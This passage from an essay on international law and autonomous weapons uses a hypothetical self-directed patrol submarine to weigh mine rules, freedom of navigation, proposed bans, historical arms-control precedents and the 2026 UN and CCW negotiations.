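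Navies faced a similar problem with mines. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, mines drifted across shipping routes, and by China's count they killed several hundred Chinese civilians. The Eighth Hague Convention of 1907 bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It also requires moored mines to become harmless if they break loose, and torpedoes if they miss. States must warn shipping about minefields as soon as military considerations allow, and remove their mines after the war. Experts now regard the convention's principles as customary law that also covers modern mines.

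Sparrow and Lucas suggest that one could see an armed autonomous submarine as a sophisticated drifting mine and prohibit it for the same reason. Under the one-hour limit for drifting mines, the patrol submarine would have had to disarm itself on day 1, soon after it dived and the officer lost control. But the limit exists because a drifting contact mine goes wherever the current takes it and explodes against any ship. The patrol submarine steers itself and is designed to avoid attacking ships that aren't its targets. If it does this well, the reason for the limit applies much less to it.

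Sparrow and Lucas are cautious about treating CAPTOR, the moored torpedo launcher, as evidence that people will tolerate autonomous weapons in open water. The launcher stays in one place and attacks only submarines, so crews on the surface had little to fear from it. People might react very differently to a weapon that roamed and attacked surface ships, especially if it sank a ferry. Lawyers also disagree about which rules govern CAPTOR. The San Remo Manual's commentary suggests that it may be a system for delivering a weapon rather than a weapon, while the German scholar Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg would apply the rules for torpedoes. On either view, the launcher is distinct from the torpedo, and the same may be true of the patrol submarine and its torpedo.

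### Can fear close a sea lane?

Even a very accurate weapon might keep merchant ships in port. Sparrow and Lucas argue that freedom of navigation exists to support trade, so the test is whether shipowners are willing to send their ships to sea. Their beliefs about the danger could then matter as much as the danger itself. Some owners might accept a risk from crewed warships but refuse a smaller one from machines, because they think only people should decide to kill.

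The first part of this claim is clearly right. After the Houthis began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, traffic through the Suez Canal fell by roughly half, although their weapons hit only a small share of the ships that sailed there. Avoiding the route can be rational. If an insurer charges 1 per cent of the value of a $100 million ship for one passage, and a detour costs $800,000, the owner saves $200,000 by taking the detour, even when everyone expects the ship would almost certainly have arrived safely.

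A navy does not violate freedom of navigation merely by frightening people. Crewed submarines also frighten people, and Sparrow and Lucas expect states to accept autonomous submarines eventually, as they accepted crewed ones. If fear alone were enough, a false rumour that shipowners believed could prohibit a weapon. Fear is a stronger objection if the navy could easily reduce it but does not try. The navy could keep its autonomous submarines away from the main shipping routes, publish what they will not attack and let neutral experts examine the tests. It could also warn ships about the general area where the submarines operate, though this would sacrifice some secrecy.

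A state might also be tempted to exploit fear of these weapons. A navy that wants to stop trade with an enemy port can declare a blockade, but the law requires it to enforce the blockade effectively and impartially. Sparrow and Lucas doubt that autonomous craft could do much of this, since they probably cannot capture ships. A state might instead announce that autonomous submarines are operating near the port, whether or not it has any, and let insurers stop the traffic. Such an announcement would be objectionable however accurate the submarines were, because its purpose would be to keep peaceful ships away without accepting the duties of a blockade.

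The attack on day 19 did not violate anyone's freedom of navigation, since the frigate was an enemy warship and no neutral ship was nearby. The patrol as a whole is harder to judge because its effect on neutral ships depends on where it takes place. In an empty part of the ocean, it would interfere with hardly anyone, but in a busy strait the navy would owe neutral ships a good deal of evidence that they were safe. The submarine would also have to stop being dangerous when its patrol ended. If it failed to return on day 30, it should disarm itself, for the same reason navies have to clear their mines.

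A navy might want to call an autonomous submarine a vessel when claiming freedom of navigation, but a weapon when explaining why it ignored a surrender. Sparrow and Lucas note that the claim to free navigation assumes the submarine is a vessel. If the navy relies on that claim, it should build the submarine to recognise surrender and help survivors. If it calls the submarine a weapon, it needs to explain why this weapon may roam for 30 days when a drifting mine may stay dangerous for only an hour. Better targeting is a good explanation where neutral ships are concerned, but it does not protect a crew that has surrendered.

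## Is a ban justified?

A treaty could forbid navies to deploy the patrol submarine at all, which would make it unnecessary to decide whether it is a vessel or a weapon. Campaigners have asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. But people who want to "ban killer robots" may have quite different rules in mind, and only some of those rules would forbid deploying the submarine.

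### Four kinds of ban

A ban on development would stop states from designing and building autonomous weapons. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids its members to develop, produce or keep chemical weapons, and inspectors visit their factories. A ban on use is weaker, because states can still build and store the weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of poison gas, and many states joined on condition that they could still use it against an enemy who used it first.

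Other proposals would ban only some autonomous weapons. A ban on weapons aimed at people would cover a gun that fires on soldiers by itself but not a missile that attacks radars. A ban on unpredictable weapons would cover any weapon whose effects its users cannot adequately understand or foresee, whatever it attacks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes both bans and wants restrictions on the remaining autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2026) states that its aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons".

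| Rule | Patrol submarine | Phalanx, firing by itself | Harbour gun that fires on divers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on development | Illegal to build | Illegal to build without an exemption | Illegal to build |
| Ban on use | Legal to build, illegal to send out | Illegal to switch on without an exemption | Legal to build, illegal to switch on |
| Ban on weapons aimed at people | Legal | Legal | Illegal |
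| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Depends on how well its users understand it | Legal | Depends on how well its users understand it |

A ban on development is the hardest to write. A submarine that needs human approval to fire has the same sonar, batteries and navigation as one that doesn't, and much of the same software. Engineers could turn the first into the second in an afternoon with a software update, so the treaty would have to forbid both or leave navies able to make the forbidden weapon quickly. A ban on use avoids this problem, but it leaves a navy with a weapon it may be tempted to use when it starts losing a war.

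### From a moral objection to a treaty

Asaro or Sparrow could be right that killing by machine is wrong, and a treaty might still be a bad idea. Someone who wants to get from the objection to a ban needs several further premises:

1. It is wrong to use autonomous weapons to kill people, at least in most cases.
2. States can define the weapons so that the ban covers the wrongful uses and little else.
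3. Enough states would comply, or complying would be worthwhile even for a state whose enemies did not.
4. The military cost is acceptable, counting any lives that the weapons would have saved.
5. No milder rule would do as well.
6. Therefore states should ban the weapons by treaty.

The second premise is a problem for Asaro, whose definition covers contact mines and Phalanx. Sari (2026), a professor of international law at Exeter, notes that more than twenty other states have adopted Phalanx since the US Navy developed it. None of them is likely to sign a treaty that leaves its ships open to missiles, so the treaty would need exemptions. Each exemption would need a reason that does not also justify exempting the patrol submarine. There is a fairly good reason to exempt Phalanx, because it mostly destroys missiles, which carry no people.

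Compliance depends on what each navy wants. Two rival navies might both prefer to do without autonomous submarines as long as the other does too. In that case, only the fear that the other will cheat would lead either to build them, and good inspections can remove that fear. But if each would gain by cheating even when it was certain that the other was complying, inspections are not enough, and something else has to discourage cheating. Moral objections can help, since officers who think a weapon is wrong have a reason not to use it even if they wouldn't be caught.

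Inspectors cannot tell from a submarine's hull whether its software needs human permission to attack. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in a paper for the campaign group ICRAC. For every attack, a state would record what the operator saw and decided, and compute a short code from the record. It would deposit the code with a treaty organisation and keep the record secret. If someone later questioned an attack, inspectors could ask for the record and check it against the code, because an altered record would produce a different one. The scheme would work well for a surface boat with a radio link. If a submarine could not transmit, the navy could deposit the code only after the patrol, which would give it time to invent a record.

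The first premise is not strictly necessary, because states sometimes limit weapons that nobody considers immoral. In 1922 the main naval powers limited their battleships because an arms race was expensive and dangerous. Someone with no moral objection to the patrol submarine might still worry that it could sink a warship during a crisis, when the other side would have no way of knowing whether anyone had ordered the attack. That is a good reason to keep such submarines in port while two countries are close to war, but a weaker reason to forbid them once the countries are fighting.

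### Asaro's norm and Sparrow's treaty

Asaro wanted states to agree on a norm before autonomous weapons spread. Once navies have bought and trained with them, officers will have plans that depend on the weapons and companies will have contracts to protect. A clear early rule would also give engineers a reason to work on systems that help people decide.

Asaro's proposed rule concerns how someone makes the decision to kill and does not list forbidden devices, so it does not go out of date when engineers invent a new one. But diplomats can accept the wording and still disagree about what counts as a decision. If an officer's order at launch counts, a navy could sign the treaty and keep sending out its submarine. Asaro would call that a misreading, so the treaty would need to state that a human must decide on each individual target.

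Sparrow's treaty would declare autonomous weapons evil in themselves, as he thinks happened with chemical weapons. The history of chemical weapons supports him in one respect, because it shows that a weapon can be lastingly banned without being sharply different, morally, from accepted weapons. At the Hague conference of 1899, the American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan refused to support a ban on gas shells. He saw no sense in being tender about gassing men when everyone accepted that a navy could torpedo an ironclad at midnight and leave hundreds of sailors to drown. Jenkins and Purves use the same kind of argument against Sparrow when they compare autonomous weapons with cruise missiles. Mahan's comparison was reasonable, but most of the world still came to regard gas as a special evil.

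History gives less reason to expect such a ban to work. Fear of retaliation probably did as much as conscience to keep gas off European battlefields in the Second World War. Italy used gas against Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, when their victims were poorly placed to retaliate with gas of their own.

Sparrow holds that killing by machine is disrespectful partly because people understand it that way. The treaty he wants would strengthen that understanding, and so strengthen his reason for having the treaty. This apparent circularity need not be a fault, since a law against desecrating graves also helps to preserve the attitude that makes desecration an insult. But a treaty that merely regulates autonomous weapons could weaken his argument, because people may then come to see them as ordinary equipment.

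### The Martens clause and public conscience

Some campaigners think the law already contains a basis for a ban. In 1899 Fyodor Martens, a lawyer in the Russian delegation at The Hague, proposed a clause for situations that no treaty covered. The modern version, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, says that civilians and combatants in those situations remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that fully autonomous weapons conflict with both humanity and public conscience.

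Lawyers disagree about what the Martens clause does. On the most modest reading, it means only that something isn't automatically allowed because no treaty forbids it. On a somewhat stronger reading, it requires courts to interpret unclear rules in the more humane way. The most ambitious reading makes public conscience a source of law in its own right, so that a weapon could become illegal because enough people abhor it. Only this last reading would make the patrol submarine illegal without a treaty.

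Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the clause applies only where treaties leave a gap, and that many treaty rules already govern weapons. This answers the most ambitious reading well but the other two less well. The existing rules concern whom an attacker may strike and how much harm the attack may cause. None of them clearly settles whether a machine may make the choice, so there seems to be a gap, even if the clause does not specify how to fill it.

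Public conscience is also hard to measure. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 94 per cent of people questioned in a British survey wanted a treaty to control AI weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, published the survey with the polling company Dynata in October 2026. People can support controls without wanting a ban. Someone who favours Lucas's performance standard, for example, could have answered yes.

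Government votes are another possible sign of public conscience. In a UN vote in October 2026, 163 states supported negotiations and 14 voted no or abstained. But before the International Court of Justice gave its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the UN General Assembly had repeatedly condemned their use. The judges still found no general rule against it, partly because many states had voted against the resolutions or abstained. Opposition is much smaller this time, but it includes the United States and Russia. Judges looking for a customary rule give particular weight to the states it would affect most, which for a rule about autonomous submarines would be those with large navies.

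### The case against a ban

Schmitt and Thurnher think existing law is enough. It already forbids weapons that cannot be aimed at a lawful target and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. An autonomous weapon with either flaw is therefore already illegal, but an autonomous weapon need not have either. If it has neither, the law still regulates each attack made with it. They argue that even a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants may be lawful where there are no civilians, for example in an attack on warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes.

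This reply is a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate, but it does not address Asaro's or Sparrow's objection, since neither depends on a risk to civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher could answer, with some merit, that the law should leave contested moral views alone, but states have banned other practices, including the mutilation of the dead, mainly on moral grounds.

It is also unclear which existing law would be enough. In September 2026 Türkiye told a group of government experts that it was not a party to the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate said that each "must" in the experts' draft bound a state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. She added that accepting the draft did not mean accepting its rules as settled customary law. The United States has not joined the 1977 treaty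 either. If two navies deploy the same type of submarine under different rules about precautions, a new treaty could help simply by giving them the same rules.

Lucas prefers professional norms to a treaty. A general ban would forbid even the machines that pass his test, so a navy would have to risk a crew on a mission that a machine could carry out at least as lawfully. On his premises, this wrongs the crew. Someone who accepts those premises can still support a ban on machines that have not passed the test. Such a ban might cover nearly all offensive machines at sea for years, because the evidence is so hard to get there.

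In a 2013 essay, Anderson and Waxman gave more practical reasons against a ban. Autonomy arrives in small steps. A navy may improve a missile's seeker, then its ability to reject decoys, then its ability to choose among several ships, without ever deciding to build an autonomous weapon. Anderson and Waxman also doubted that the states most likely to misuse the weapons would comply. Above all, they feared that a ban would stop the development of weapons that harm fewer civilians. They wanted states, led by the United States, to gradually work out shared standards within existing law.

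The small steps that Anderson and Waxman describe matter less if the definition depends on who selected the target, because a better seeker does not change how a weapon is classified when the captain chose which ship to attack. Some borderline cases will remain, as with most laws.

Their fear about civilians is more serious, especially in crowded waters where a machine might make fewer mistakes than a frightened crew. But a ban on use would let engineers keep improving target recognition for systems that advise people, as Asaro suggests. States could also give the ban a time limit. In 1899 they agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, partly because they did not know what aircraft would become. When they renewed the ban in 1907, several major powers refused to join, and within a decade aircraft were bombing cities. A time limit makes agreement easier, but it also lets states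 easily abandon the ban just as the weapon becomes useful.

The claim that a ban would be premature is somewhat weaker than it was in 2013. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), militaries already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. People drafting a ban therefore don't have to guess what these weapons will look like. But no navy is publicly known to have deployed anything like the patrol submarine, so a rule about it would still come early. As with new technology in general, people know too little to regulate a weapon well while it is new, and by the time they know enough, too many people depend on it.

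A ban that some states evade can still be worth having, because it gives other states grounds to punish them. Lucas's professional norms are no harder to evade, since an eight-hour seminar for engineers is unlikely to stop a government that would secretly break a treaty. The objection that states will evade a ban is strongest when a single violation could win a war against navies that complied.

### Submarines and blinding lasers

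Britain tried to abolish the submarine at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a few years after German submarines had nearly cut off its food supply. France and the other major naval powers refused. Submarines were cheap and let a weaker navy threaten a stronger one. The French could also see that Britain had the most to gain from abolition, because it had a huge surface fleet and depended on merchant shipping. Britain tried again in London in 1930, with American support, but failed.

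The conferences did produce rules for using submarines against merchant ships. A 1922 treaty never came into force because France did not ratify it, but by 1936 the main naval powers, including Germany, had accepted that a submarine must normally ensure a merchant crew's safety before sinking their ship. To obey this rule, a submarine usually had to surface and give up the concealment that protected it. A German submarine torpedoed the liner Athenia without warning on the day Britain entered the war in 1939. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

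Germany also shows how a ban on development can fail. The Treaty of Versailles forbade it to have submarines. In the 1920s its navy secretly paid for a design office in the Netherlands, where German engineers stayed in practice by designing submarines for other countries. When Germany began to build its own again in 1935, it already had designs that had been tested.

The ban on blinding lasers is the favourite precedent of people who want to ban autonomous weapons. In October 1995, states added a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework treaty for rules on particular weapons. It forbids using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. A Chinese company had offered such a weapon for sale earlier that year, and the United States had been developing lasers that could damage eyes, but no army had used them widely. The ban has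 held up well so far.

Armies gave up little when states agreed in 1995 to a protocol banning blinding laser weapons. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him, and the protocol still allows lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and dazzling sensors, so hardly anyone had a reason to cheat. The definition of a banned laser was also fairly easy to apply, because a laser built to blind people differs in purpose, and often in power and optics, from one built to measure distances.

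The patrol submarine is much more like the crewed submarines of 1921. It offers a smaller navy a cheap way to threaten a larger one, and nothing else does the same job, since a submarine that has to signal for permission to attack reveals itself. A rule requiring human approval would come under the same pressure during a long war as the rule of 1936 did, but it would not necessarily fail. The old rule all but forbade submarines to destroy trade, which was what their navies most wanted them to do. Navies would have much more freedom under a rule that let autonomous vessels defend ships and attack enemy warships that a person had identified, but not roam for weeks looking for targets.

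A treaty can also be worth something to victims even when it does not save them. The 1936 rule still applied after it had been violated, and the judges at Nuremberg used it to assess Dönitz's conduct. It gave the merchant crews who drowned a legal complaint against him that they would not otherwise have had.

### People and warships under the Red Cross proposal

The Red Cross proposal would ban weapons that select individual soldiers as targets, but could allow a weapon that selects a frigate with 150 people aboard. This distinction looks odd, because the attack on the frigate could kill far more people.

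The main defence of treating warships differently from people as targets is that warships are easier to recognise than individual fighters and remain lawful targets for longer. In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The distinction is therefore principled, although there are exceptions, such as a frigate that has surrendered or is picking up survivors.

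The Red Cross line is much less principled as an expression of the moral objections. Asaro defends it by contrasting the removal of a threat with the destruction of people, but a navy that fires a heavy torpedo at a frigate knows that many of the crew will probably die. If it is disrespectful or degrading for a machine to decide on someone's death, it seems no less so when that person is aboard a ship. Those who support the line for moral reasons should probably think of it as a first step.

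Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, may want to go further. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that he has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice". The patrol submarine does not target people by design, but a diplomat who wanted to protect ships' crews could argue that it does in practice.

The line is also sometimes hard to draw at sea. Suppose one autonomous gun guards a naval base against enemy divers, and another against the small underwater vehicles that carry them. Either gun would kill the divers, but only the first is aimed at people. If the base is fenced off and nobody dives there for pleasure, the first gun may even carry less risk of error than the patrol submarine. A simple rule will always give some odd results like this, but a navy could more easily argue its way around a more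 exact one.

The Red Cross proposal would affect the patrol mainly through its restrictions on the weapons it does not ban. These include limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, limiting how long, how widely and on what scale a weapon operates, and requiring effective human supervision, with a chance to intervene and switch the weapon off (ICRC, 2022). A frigate is military by nature, but the patrol lasts 30 days and nobody supervises it. If states adopted these restrictions in a strong form, the patrol would be illegal even though the submarine was not banned.

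Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature matters a great deal at sea because it separates a frigate, which is always a military object, from a tanker, which becomes one only because of what it is doing. Without the limit, a state could order an autonomous submarine to attack tankers that supply an army and rely on software to identify them. According to the ICRC's working paper, the experts had removed the limit from their draft by August 2026, and the draft also contained no ban on weapons aimed at people. In ICRC (2026), its summary of the paper, the organisation asked states to include both rules in a binding treaty, but it thought the draft was a strong enough basis for starting negotiations.

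### The expert group's draft

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. In its last three-year mandate, the expert group had to draft elements of a possible agreement without settling whether it would be binding. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The UN disarmament office's document list (UNODA, 2026) includes further drafts from June, July and September 2026, followed by a final report. The group adopted that report by consensus, according to a transcript of a later preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026).

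Shortly before the group finished, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the group understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do. The group had considered wordings based on purpose and not adopted them. In the laser protocol, by contrast, the designer's purpose is central. A test based on capability prevents a navy from escaping the definition by calling its submarine a surveillance craft, but it also covers many weapons that a crew could use with or without approving each attack.

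The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", which is a group that the people planning the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a class of targets and the system decides which objects in that class to attack, the definition applies. It therefore covers the patrol submarine, which was ordered to attack enemy warships in general, but not a missile fired at a flotilla that the crew has located. The explanation is less clear about a formation that scatters after launch, though a navy could argue that its planners had still identified those particular ships.

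Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it created no new obligations. It also read the text as allowing a system to perform autonomous functions within limits a human had authorised in advance, and said that references to control and judgement did not require constant direct human control. A government that reads the draft this way could probably accept it and still defend the patrol, because the officer authorised the area, the period and the kind of target.

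### The votes and the November conference

The UN General Assembly cannot make binding rules about weapons, but its votes show where governments stand. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favour and Russia and India among those against. That resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. Two years later, in resolution 80/57, the Assembly asked the parties to the convention to work towards completing the draft "with a view to future negotiations".

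A new resolution went further and asked the parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved it by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. According to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained, and North Korea had just boasted of a torpedo system with artificial intelligence. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December.

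A state can vote for negotiations without supporting a ban, or even a binding treaty. Edwards reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding agreement. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft.

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November for the convention's Seventh Review Conference. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had asked for a draft treaty within a year. The Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee had proposed negotiating one by 2028. The United States wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the presence of observers, among them the European Union and campaign groups.

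*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the last night. Løvold supports a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told him, but the final text he gives matches other reports. At about two in the morning, the proposal on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

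The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate. The expert group will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both have a point, because states have agreed for the first time to produce some kind of instrument, but any one of them can prevent it from becoming a treaty.

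The naval powers are divided. Russia resisted most openly. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays a Guardian report in Romanian, says that diplomats quoted in the newspaper thought the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. China abstained in October but in November apparently expressed support for a new protocol, or at least willingness to accept one. The same report lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the states that opposed a binding law, but also says that European and NATO states supported a protocol or were open to one. Both claims could be true if some governments preferred a non-binding agreement but would not have blocked a treaty. None of the five listed states voted against the October resolution.

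Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but the convention currently has no protocol about them (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A navy that sent out the patrol submarine tomorrow would not break any treaty written for such weapons.

### A treaty without the largest navies

States that want a ban could negotiate one outside the convention, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. States did this for antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties went ahead without the United States, Russia and China, and supporters hoped the stigma would influence even states that stayed out.

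Stigma has probably had some effect, but it did not keep Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland in the mine treaty. All five border Russia, and in 2025 they announced that they were leaving. They had complied while they felt safe, then decided under threat that going without mines weakened their defences too much. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same risk at a time when many governments expect war.

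Such a treaty would also do less at sea than on land. Dozens of countries can afford small armed drones, and many of them might join. Far fewer can build a submarine that patrols by itself for a month, and several of those oppose binding rules. A treaty among the rest would protect few crews directly. It might still affect the large navies through their allies, who could inconvenience an alliance that relies on shared bases by refusing to let autonomous submarines use their ports or patrol their waters.

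The large navies might accept a narrower agreement more readily. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to prevent dangerous incidents between their warships and aircraft at sea. It banned no weapons but set rules for how crews should manoeuvre near each other and what signals they should give, because neither side wanted a collision to start a war. A similar agreement on autonomous submarines could limit the length of patrols, require a way to recall them, and keep armed ones out of busy straits in peacetime. Asaro and Sparrow would find it inadequate, since the machine could still choose which crew to kill. But navies have their own reasons to want such limits, which would reduce the danger of an attack after a ceasefire.
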